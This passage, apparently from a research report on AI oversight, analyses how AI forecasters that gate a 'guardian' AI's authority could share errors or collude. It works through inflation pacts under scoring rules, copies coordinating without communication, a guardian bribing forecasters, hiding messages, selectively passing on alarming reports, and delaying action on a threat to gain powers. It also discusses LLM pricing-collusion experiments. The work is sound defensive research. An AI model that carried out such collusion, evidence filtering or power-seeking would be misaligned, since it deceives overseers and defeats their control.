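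Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this for AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the reference used to measure the judges' errors contains random noise, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

Spiro's data allow a rough correction, which is not in the paper. The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. About 0.013 of this comes from their average lean towards "yes", leaving a variance of 0.162. With a correlation of 0.77, the shared part of that variance is about 0.125. The Metaculus community's forecasts scored 0.084 on the same questions. If the community's whole score was due to luck, the models' own mistakes account for 0.162 − 0.084 = 0.078, and the part they share is 0.125 − 0.084 = 0.041. The correlation between the models' real mistakes is then

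0.041 / 0.078 ≈ 0.53

On the same assumption, three models with completely unrelated mistakes would still have shown an error correlation of about 0.52.

The corrected figure depends on how much of the community's score was luck. The community surely made some mistakes, and if luck accounts for only 0.06, the correlation rises to 0.64. But the community may also have seen news that the models had not, which would make the outcomes less predictable for the models. If luck accounts for 0.10, the correlation falls to 0.40. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for the questions whose answers the models probably hadn't seen in training.

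A true correlation of around 0.5 would make three models worth 1.5 independent forecasters and any number of them worth at most two. This is still poor, but a second or third model would help more than Spiro's figure suggests. A correlation of 0.5 is also close to the 0.59 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found on Fermi questions, whose answers don't depend on luck. Neither study tested the best systems of late 2026. Spiro's models gave a single number without doing any research, and Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off their models' extended reasoning.

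Kohli's figure could be too high for a similar reason. Where the 100 people split almost evenly, the majority answer is a doubtful standard, so judges who all chose the other answer may not have been wrong.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious cause is shared training text, because the big developers all train on much of the public internet. Spiro compared how far the models and the Metaculus community each leaned towards "yes" in five subject areas. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both overstated the probability of "yes" by about 25 points. The models may therefore have learned their biases from people. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28.

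Developers also train their models in similar ways after this first stage, rewarding them for being helpful and following instructions. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained this way. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether this later training creates the similarity or only reveals it. They trained a model on a small set of instructions that included one new metaphor for each of several subjects, such as time. When the model already favoured a metaphor, it used that metaphor in 48 to 92% of its answers after training. When the metaphor was one the model would never have produced, such as time as a sandwich, a single example had no effect, but five to seven repetitions did. They conclude that models learn their preferences mostly in the first stage. If this is also true of forecasts, which they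 did not test, developers can't make two forecasters independent just by changing the later training.

Some developers have built on another developer's base model, so their models share more than training text. Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was about 8 percentage points higher between models with the same architecture and about 7 points higher between models from the same company. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, any number of judges from one family would be worth at most 1.9 independent judges, while judges from different families could be worth up to 2.9. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones. Models from different companies can also make nearly all the same errors. One of Google's models and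 one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Developers also train models on the output of other models, a process called distillation. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) describes twenty student models that started with the same weights, learned from the same teacher's answers, and ended up with almost identical spreads of answers. If twenty companies each distilled the same model in this way, their forecasts would give a guardian's overseers little more information than a single forecast.

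Subliminal learning is a stranger effect, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually disappeared when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by training all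 the weights of a small model. They also found that much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number.

The effect is much weaker between different models. Tang and colleagues counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every untreated student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student started as the same model, and in 14% when they had different architectures. Among affected students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when the starting model was the same and 2.5 when the architectures differed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student from the same family as its teacher named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a student from another family did so in a few percent.

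Although none of these experiments was about forecasts of danger, they suggest that a forecaster shouldn't train on text written by the guardian, especially if both come from the same base model. The text could pass on the guardian's leanings even after someone had removed every mention of a threat.

Determining how much each cause contributes is much harder. Kim and colleagues found associations, and the features they measured explain between a third and three fifths of the variation in shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that shared errors could come from similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key. Only the distillation and fine-tuning experiments changed one thing and observed the result, but they used simple preferences and small models.

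### Does shared error lean towards alarm?

Shared errors would be especially dangerous for a guardian's overseers if those errors mostly overstated threats, and there is some evidence that they do. All three of Spiro's models gave "yes" too high a probability on average, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Averaging the three still leaves a bias of 11 points. If the same bias applied to a threat with a true risk of 2%, the average forecast would be 13%, enough to pass a 10% trigger.

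But the lean probably varies with how likely the event is. A model that hedges by moving its forecasts towards 50% will seem to lean towards "yes" on any set of questions where most of the answers are no. Hedging would still inflate estimates of rare catastrophes, because 50% is far above the true risk. All fifteen models showed a similar pattern on the Fermi questions, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

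A lean towards "yes" is also different from a lean towards danger, since "yes" is the reassuring answer to a question such as "Will the ceasefire hold?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also cites a study of nearly 38,000 question variations in which models answering in English leaned towards "no". Spiro's models had their smallest lean, about 7 points, on geopolitics, the subject closest to war. Overseers should therefore measure their own forecasters' lean instead of assuming that it is towards alarm.

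Overseers can check whether an ensemble leans towards "yes" by asking each question both ways. Suppose it gives a 12% chance that a pandemic will begin this year and a 95% chance that the year will pass without one. The two answers add up to 107%, so the ensemble leans towards "yes". Averaging the 12% with the 5% implied by the other answer gives 8.5%, which is below the trigger. If the answers had been 12% and 88%, the wording would not be the problem, but hedging or real alarmism could be. To check for those, the overseers would have to compare the ensemble's low forecasts with how often such events happen.

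### When every forecaster fails at once

The errors that matter most are those that all the forecasters share, when every one of them overlooks the same threat or raises the same false alarm. Even accurate error correlations between pairs of forecasters can fail to show how often this happens. For example, three forecasters might each miss 10 threats out of 100, with each pair missing 2 of the same threats. Those 2 could be the same for every pair, so that all three forecasters miss them, or different for each pair, so that at least one forecaster catches each threat. The correlation between each pair is the same in both cases.

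*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on their correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8%. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of sentence pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than 0.1%.

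A mathematics problem that every model gets wrong may just be very hard. A new kind of threat could be hard in the same way if nothing in any model's training data resembles it. Adding more forecasters with the same gap in their training data would not help.

### An audit before deployment

The forecasts alone can't tell overseers how much error their forecasters share. If three forecasters all say 12%, the risk may be 12%, or it may be 4% and all three may have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that some outside standard is always necessary. An audit therefore has to use questions with known or soon-to-be-known answers:

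1. **Trace the connections.** List each forecaster's base model, its main training data, any models whose output it learned from, and its search tools. Include the guardian in the list. Treat two systems with the same base model as one forecaster until the tests below show otherwise.
2. **Choose the questions.** Use several hundred on subjects close to the guardian's work, and make sure that they will resolve within months and after every forecaster's training has ended. Hide market prices and the other forecasters' answers.
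3. **Vary the evidence.** Have every forecaster answer alone, once using its own research and once using a common file. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), recommends reporting both how different the models are and how far their evidence overlaps, since even very different models can repeat the same false rumour.
4. **Allow for luck.** Afrin and Shihab suggest using two yardsticks with unrelated errors. Auditors could measure one forecaster's errors against the outcomes and another's against a good human panel's forecasts. The covariance between the two sets of errors then leaves out the luck of the outcome, provided that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the models'. If the panel shares a mistake with them, this method will hide it. Auditors could also replay a simulation such as the earlier Freeciv games many times to estimate the true probability.
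5. **Look for identical mistakes.** *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models choose the same wrong answer with how often other models fall for it. Agreement well above that baseline suggests a hidden connection, while agreement near it may only mean that the wrong answer is tempting.
6. **Count the joint failures.** Record each time every forecaster was badly wrong in the same direction. If this never happens in 300 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
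7. **Report the effective number with its margin of error.** With 100 questions, a measured correlation of 0.5 could plausibly be anything from about 0.35 to 0.65. Three forecasters would then be worth between 1.3 and 1.8.

The overseers should decide beforehand what effective number they will accept, and repeat the audit whenever a developer updates one of the models. They should also run the same tests between the guardian and each forecaster. A forecaster that makes the same mistakes as the guardian provides little check on it, even if the two are not deliberately coordinating. A later part of the audit would have to look for deliberate coordination.

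The audit's main weakness is that it uses ordinary questions. Forecasters who make different mistakes about elections and disease clusters might still share a mistake about engineered pandemics, particularly if they have all read the same few experts.

### What diversity costs

The forecaster that makes the most unusual mistakes may also make the largest ones. Whether it is worth adding depends on both. Suppose overseers have one forecaster and are considering averaging its forecasts equally with those of a weaker one whose typical error is k times as large. From the variance of the average, the weaker forecaster helps only if

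k² + 2ρk < 3

| Error correlation | Largest useful k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.77 | 1.13 |

A second forecaster can be 73% less accurate than the first and still improve the average of their forecasts if their errors are unrelated, but only 13% less accurate if their errors have a correlation of 0.77.

Aitchison and colleagues found good evidence for diversity by testing five models on 113 Metaculus questions. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, using none more than three times, and scored the average on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. The best team included four of the five models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the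 others'. A model that had trained specifically on forecasting questions was also hard to replace. The gains are small, though, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which tends to overstate how well that team would do on new questions.

Other studies found that the best single model was hard to beat. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none did significantly better than a team made up of copies of the most accurate one. A mixture of five similarly accurate models, though, had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made up of copies of each of the five. Kohli's best judge matched or beat the full panel on all three sets of questions. Weak members can add more error than their diversity removes, as with the Metaculus team of 274 bots.

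Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, suggest choosing ensemble members one at a time, according to how much each adds to those already chosen. In their tests on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this worked better than taking the most accurate models. They also calculate a minimum error rate that no selection method can avoid. In their model of correlated errors, if every member is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, even an infinitely large ensemble would be wrong about 12% of the time.

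Choosing the single best forecaster for a guardian is hard, because records on ordinary questions are weak evidence of which one is best at forecasting catastrophes. Giving up some accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore be worthwhile if it keeps the guardian from relying on one model and its blind spots.

People may be the best source of diversity. Spiro reports that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, ten people would be worth 3.6 independent forecasters, while ten AI systems at 0.5 would be worth 1.8. This comparison is fair only if luck is treated the same way in both figures. On Kohli's measure, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, about twice the figure for the AI judges.

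That advantage could disappear if people start copying AI forecasts. Spiro checked 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release to see whether the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it may have missed some copying.

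## Collusion among forecasters and with the guardian

Suppose three forecasters all report a 30% risk when the evidence supports 5%. They may believe the figure because they share an error. They may each exaggerate without communicating, because each expects the others to reason the same way. Or they may have agreed with each other, or with the guardian, to exaggerate. The last two cases are collusion, which means coordinating reports toward an end other than accuracy.

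The three reports look the same in each case, so to tell the explanations apart, overseers have to change the forecasters' situation and see whether the forecasts change too.

| Change | Shared error | Coordination without communication | Agreed collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same evidence when the answer can't affect the guardian | Stays near 30% | Falls towards 5% | Falls towards 5% |
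| Cut the channels between forecasters and erase their memory of earlier rounds | Stays near 30% | Stays near 30% if they are copies that reason alike | Falls, unless they can renew the agreement |
| Tell one forecaster that very different systems have replaced its rivals | Stays near 30% | Falls | Falls, unless it expects the new rivals to join |

To make the change in the first row, overseers could alter the names and places in a real case and present it as an exercise in hospital planning. But a forecaster that recognised the test could keep answering 30%, and its exaggeration would look like an honest mistake.

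### An inflation pact

Consider two rivals under zero-sum scoring, where each gets its own score minus the other's. The true risk is 5%, and the guardian acts only if both forecasts reach a trigger of 10%. If both report 30%, each scores zero, exactly as if both were honest. If one of them goes back to 5%, the guardian holds back and the overseers can score both forecasts. The honest forecaster then expects to gain

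(0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625

and its rival expects to lose the same amount. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proves a similar result for experts who all hold the same belief and whose reports don't affect the outcome. Misreporting together costs them nothing, but any one of them gains by breaking ranks.

The pact therefore holds only if both forecasters value the guardian's release at more than 0.0625, or if they make the decision jointly. If both believe the risk is 30%, they have no pact to break. Each would expect to lose by reporting 5%, so nobody corrects the error.

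A pact to report 10% would still release the guardian, and it is much easier to keep than the 30% pact because a forecaster who breaks it gains only 0.05², or 0.0025. Repeated rounds also make a pact easier to keep. Suppose that one breach ends the pact for good, and that each round matters δ times as much to the forecasters as the one before. The 30% pact then holds if each forecaster values a release at 0.0625 × (1 − δ) or more. If δ is 0.9, that is 0.00625, a tenth of the original 0.0625.

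### Copies that decide as one

Two copies of one model might each reason that whatever it decides, the other will decide too, so neither would consider deviating alone. Each would compare both reporting 30% with both reporting 5%. Both options score zero, so even the slightest preference for releasing the guardian would determine which one they choose.

Ordinary scoring would deter such a pair better, provided the overseers could score the forecasts no matter what the guardian did. Each copy would then lose 0.0625 by exaggerating. Under zero-sum scoring, these losses cancel out.

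Hudson and Treutlein distinguish causal oracles, which consider only what their own answers cause, from acausal ones, which also treat their answers as evidence of what their copies will say. They hope that training will produce causal oracles by default. But a capable acausal oracle would behave like a causal one in training, where coordinating gains it nothing, so we couldn't tell from its record which kind it was. This complicates zero-sum scoring, which assumes that rival forecasters know the same things. Copies come closest to meeting that assumption, but they are also the forecasters most likely to coordinate their answers.

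### Colluding for a better score

Forecasters may collude even if they don't care what the guardian does. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under a version of the Brier score that pays for accuracy, honest reports earn them a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report 60%, they earn 2.52 if it rains and 1.92 if it doesn't. Either way they gain 0.14, which they can divide among themselves.

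Forecasters who collude only to improve their scores could accidentally give a guardian authority to act. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a theft from a high-security laboratory at 2%, 5% and 23%, and the guardian gains authority when the lowest forecast reaches 10%. If they report honestly, the guardian stays idle. But if all three report their average, 10%, they reduce their total Brier penalty by about 0.026 whether or not the theft happens, and the guardian gains authority.

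Zero-sum scoring removes this profit only if the whole panel colludes. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that any smaller group whose members disagree can still profit at the expense of the forecasters outside it. In the theft example, the three colluding forecasters would gain about 0.009 from a fourth that didn't collude. The simplest way to collude this way is to submit identical reports, so a sudden loss of disagreement is a warning sign. It isn't proof, because honest forecasters may also agree.

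Neyman and Roughgarden designed a rule under which no group of forecasters can be sure of profiting by colluding. A group's total reward depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average always lowers the total under at least one outcome. The group may still expect to gain overall. With three or more honest forecasters, the rule also makes everyone's expected reward depend on how predictable the outcome is, which again gives them an incentive to steer the guardian.

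Edwards proposes scoring randomly drawn pairs of forecasters against each other, and argues that no group can then expect to gain. But averaged over the possible draws, each forecaster gets its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Chun and Shachter showed that a group can exploit this rule, so a group that forms before the draw can still expect to gain.

Hudson assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, so they never disagree in the way these schemes require. Cooperation can even help the overseers in that setting. The guarantee for averages fails when three or more forecasters act separately, but Hudson proves that it holds again if groups can change their reports together. All the forecasters but one can then raise their scores by jointly exposing the remaining one's false report. Hudson proves that the guarantee also holds if the overseers occasionally leave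 a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average. Both proofs assume that forecasters care only about their scores, so neither rules out collusion among forecasters who want the guardian released.

When nobody will ever see the outcome, forecasters who are scored against each other's reports can gain by agreeing to report a falsehood, but only if enough of them join. In an example with 100 participants, *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates that at least 45 must join. The threshold is roughly a fixed share of the participants, so about five would be enough in a panel of ten.

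### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that designers can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent oracles. Collusion is easier when there are few systems, when it can succeed without all of them taking part, and when they have similar histories and goals. It is also easier when the systems interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold.

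Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and often have ordinary reasons to. Several different systems will propose better answers than one. Critics with opposing goals will catch mistakes, and any one of them could expose a deception. If a model is fixed and keeps no memory of earlier questions, each question is a single round for it. A system that gets only the information it needs may be unable to identify the other systems involved. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* also proposes limits on communication.

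The number of a guardian's forecasters who must collude for a pact to succeed depends on how the overseers combine the forecasts. If every forecast must reach the threshold for action, one honest forecaster can defeat the pact. If the overseers use the median of five forecasts, three colluders are enough.

Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than their designers would notice whenever they could all do better by cooperating. Without exchanging messages, each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate too. Their goals wouldn't have to be similar, as long as they were not exact opposites. Zero-sum scoring makes two forecasters' scores exact opposites, but both could still want the guardian released.

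Drexler answers that such systems would also realise that deception was risky, because some of the others would be unlike them, including critics with a reason to expose them. Systems with unrelated goals also have no obvious reason to side with each other rather than with people. If overseers retire any forecaster they catch lying, each one has a reason to confess before another does.

Training should also discourage collusion, because it pushes each forecaster towards whatever improves its own score. A pact formed during training would therefore tend to break up. A pact could more easily survive if it applied only to situations that training rarely covers, such as a real emergency.

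Drexler's argument is strong for systems that can't easily predict one another, but much weaker for a panel of leading language models, which already make many of the same mistakes and may be good at predicting one another's reasoning.

### Safe answers that combine badly

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that individually safe answers may be dangerous together. Suppose designers are confident that no 5-bit message, which allows 32 possible answers, could do harm, but they want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half would be safe by itself, but the oracles could choose halves that combine into a harmful answer.

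The designers can avoid this by scoring the first oracle and shutting it down before they start the second. That requires a way to check half an answer by itself. Forecasts of threats may also take months to resolve, and a guardian's overseers can't wait that long before asking the next question.

Small exaggerations can combine in the same way. Suppose five oracles each assess a different terrorist group, and each group independently has a 2% chance of attacking. The chance of at least one attack is 9.6%, just below a 10% trigger. If every oracle reports 9% instead, no single forecast reaches the trigger, but together they imply a 38% chance of an attack. Overseers should therefore check combined forecasts for exaggeration as well as individual ones.

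### Language models that keep prices high

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues found that language models setting prices for competing sellers kept those prices above the competitive level, even though nobody had designed the models to collude. According to the paper, Fish and colleagues describe their experiments as the first to study this behavior.

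*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collusion continues when the sellers differ. The sellers, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices over many rounds. Each was given its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula linking prices to sales. The researchers made sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and varied how much of their rivals' past prices they could see.

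| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient model and a simpler learning algorithm that kept adapting | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |

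Pairs of patient models emphasised avoiding price wars when explaining their prices. Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices further, although coordination took longer. The main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, and instructions to avoid collusion affected its behaviour.

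These results support much of Drexler's list, but going from two forecasters to three may not help a guardian's overseers, and two sizes of the same model are not diverse enough.

The comparison with forecasting is loose, however. The researchers told the sellers to pursue profit, and high prices raised profits for all of them. Forecasters under zero-sum scoring can't all raise their scores, so they would need another reason to collude, such as wanting the guardian released. Sellers also learned the result of each price immediately, whereas forecasters may wait months. The experiments are better evidence of which conditions favour coordination than of how often forecasters would coordinate.

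### What the guardian could offer

A guardian that seeks more authority could give forecasters a reason to collude. Suppose it values its release at 0.2, on the same scale as the scores. It could give each of two forecasters the 0.0625 they forgo by staying in the 30% pact, a total of 0.125, and still gain 0.075. In the 10% pact, each forecaster forgoes only 0.0025, so the guardian could compensate almost 80 of them and still gain.

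The guardian could bribe a forecaster with something other than money, such as computing time or evidence that helps it score well on other questions. Evidence would be harder to detect as a bribe, because forecasters have good reasons to want what the guardian's surveillance has found. The overseers should therefore receive all such evidence themselves and pass it to every forecaster at the same time. They could also multiply the scores by 100. Even in the 10% pact, a forecaster would then gain 0.25 by breaking the agreement, which is more than the guardian's release is worth to it.

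A guardian and a forecaster built on the same model might not need a bribe to collude. Like two copies of a forecaster, they might coordinate just by reasoning alike.

### Defences

Forecasters from different companies are less likely to all make the same decision, but they may still have learned similar habits from similar text. The pricing experiments suggest that adding a different kind of system disrupts coordination more than adding a model of a different size. A panel that includes people or a conventional statistical model would probably be safer than a panel of chatbots from three companies.

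Overseers can make collusion harder by starting each forecaster with no memory of earlier questions, keeping its rivals' identities secret and sealing all forecasts until everyone has answered. In the earlier calculation, removing the prospect of future rounds raises the value each forecaster must place on release tenfold, from 0.00625 to 0.0625. Without memory, though, forecasters can't learn from their own recent mistakes unless overseers give them a record. Language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so closing the obvious channels may not be enough. Copies of a forecaster that reason alike can coordinate even without memory or messages.

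**Randomly drawn panels.** Suppose five of the ten forecasters in a pool belong to the 30% pact, and the overseers secretly draw three for each question. If every forecast must reach the trigger, the pact succeeds only when all three belong to it, which happens in one of every twelve draws on average. A member who has been drawn has a one in six chance that the other two are also members, but loses 0.0625 by exaggerating whether or not they are. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile only if the member values the guardian's release at more than 0.375.

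If the overseers used the median instead, the pact would succeed in half of all draws. Even under the stricter rule, members who kept exaggerating would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve questions. Random draws also don't help if everyone in the pool is a copy of the same model.

Overseers could encourage forecasters to expose a false consensus by paying any who depart from it according to how much better their forecasts score. A forecaster that disagrees only to win the reward would expect to lose money. However, luck can hide which forecast was more accurate. If the true risk is 5% and the consensus is 30%, about a dozen resolved questions would usually be enough to show that the dissenter was more accurate, but if the consensus is 10%, it would take about 300.

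The reward also has to be larger than what the forecaster would gain from the guardian's release, and the overseers may not know how much that is. The reward can't expose an error that every forecaster sincerely shares. To find such an error, the overseers need a forecaster with different evidence.

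## Linking the estimate to the guardian's authority

Even if the forecasters are honest and independent, someone has to supply their evidence, choose and pay them, combine their forecasts and decide how much the guardian may do in response. A guardian that wants more authority, or an ally that wants it to have more, could exploit any of these steps.

### Control of the evidence

A guardian with worldwide surveillance will often be the main source of evidence about a threat. It can then inflate an honest forecaster's estimate without making a false statement. Suppose the risk of an attack looked like 5% before the guardian collected 20 reports about a suspect group. Ten alarming reports each multiply the odds of an attack by 1.5, and ten reassuring ones each divide the odds by 1.5, so together they leave the estimate at 5%. If the guardian passes on six of the alarming reports and none of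 the others, a forecaster who doesn't allow for the withheld reports will arrive at 37%.

Forecasters should treat whatever the guardian tells them as a claim by the guardian, which is how it would appear in the Scientist AI's contextualised data. This includes readings from sensors that the guardian runs, even though they may look like direct measurements. The model that Bengio and colleagues describe has a variable for which statement entered the dataset at each step, so a predictor could in principle learn that the guardian mostly passes on bad news. But they assume that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis. They think this kind of selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but a guardian that supplies the data could do it deliberately.

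The best protection is information from sources the guardian doesn't control, such as hospital records, laboratory inspections and satellites run by other bodies. Where only the guardian can see something, its equipment could send the overseers a copy of every report as it arrives, and they could check a random sample. In the example, a sample of four of the 20 reports would include at least one reassuring report about 96% of the time. The sample has to come from everything the guardian collected, because checking the six reports it passed on would only confirm that those six were accurate.

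A guardian could also let a threat grow to gain extra powers. Suppose it learns of a plot in January, when the risk is 3% and a call to the police would end it. It waits until March, when the risk has reached 15% and an honest forecast is high enough to trigger those powers. Better forecasting can't prevent this, because the forecast is already right. Overseers could set a deadline for reporting new evidence and check afterwards what the guardian knew and when. If it reported late, they could also give any extra powers to somebody else, so that it gains nothing by waiting.

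### The auditors of Gujarat

Forecasters who depend on the guardian or its operator for work have an incentive to please them. The best evidence on how to remove that incentive comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that they skipped some.

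Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
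- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were largely false. They reported that only 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, but repeat readings showed 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just within the limit, at 75 to 100% of it. A guardian's overseers could look for the reverse pattern, a cluster of threat estimates just above the trigger.

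The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, although the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of that fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

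The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A flat fee does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015.

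A forecaster can have ties to the guardian besides its fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in these companies. A guardian's overseers would recruit from much the same group.

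### Team B

Independent pay and secure jobs are no protection if someone picks forecasters for their opinions. In 1976 an advisory board to President Ford believed that the National Intelligence Estimates, the official American assessments, were understating Soviet strength. The board urged George Bush, then director of central intelligence, to let outside experts examine the secret data behind the estimates, and he agreed. Two panels of experts dealt with technical questions, and a third, now usually called Team B, dealt with Soviet objectives.

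Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the team's members were "deliberately selected" from experienced analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Their task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates implied, and they decided that it could.

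Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Team B also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, predicted a mobile missile defence that never appeared, and saw the lack of evidence for a new way of detecting submarines as ominous. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later CIA history, finds that where Team B wrongly corrected specific official estimates, its corrections always made the threat look greater. The CIA was the agency under attack, so its history is not neutral, but the bomber numbers are hard to dispute.

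Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing habits such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. An internal review in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of Team B's criticism but called the charge that official estimates were consistently too low far too simplistic. The estimates had been too low at times. For several years from 1964, analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles and bombers, which it went on to do.

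The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), did not judge whose estimates were right. It thought outside review was legitimate and found the two technical panels constructive, but concluded that the third panel's membership had predetermined its result. It recommended broadly representative panels. Senator Gary Hart added that worst-case analysis has value but should not be the mainstay of an official estimate. Overseers would make that mistake if they let a guardian act on a cautious upper bound on the threat instead of a best guess.

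The choice of experts can bias the estimate even if every expert is honest. Suppose 20 experts give estimates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 20%, which average 10.5%. A panel of the five most worried would average 18%, while five drawn at random would average between about 8% and 13% roughly two times in three. Drawing the panel by lot, as Gujarat now does with auditors, prevents anyone who wants a particular answer from choosing its members, but the pool they are drawn from still has to be fair.

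### From people to AI forecasters

An AI system doesn't need a fee, but a developer that fears losing a contract could adjust its model to suit the customer. Random assignment and flat pay should reduce this risk, provided the eligible models are not near-copies of one another.

Overseers can test an AI model by giving it the same file hundreds of times and changing one detail each time, such as whether the evidence came from the guardian. This is harder with a human expert, who would remember the earlier versions. But a model that can recognise a test may answer more or less honestly because of it, like the auditors in Gujarat, whose honesty depended on the system they worked under.

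Choosing a biased panel is also much easier with AI models. In an afternoon, someone can try 20 combinations of model and instructions and assemble a Team B from those that give the most alarming threat estimates. Overseers should therefore fix the models, versions and instructions in advance and keep a record of every run, including those they don't use.

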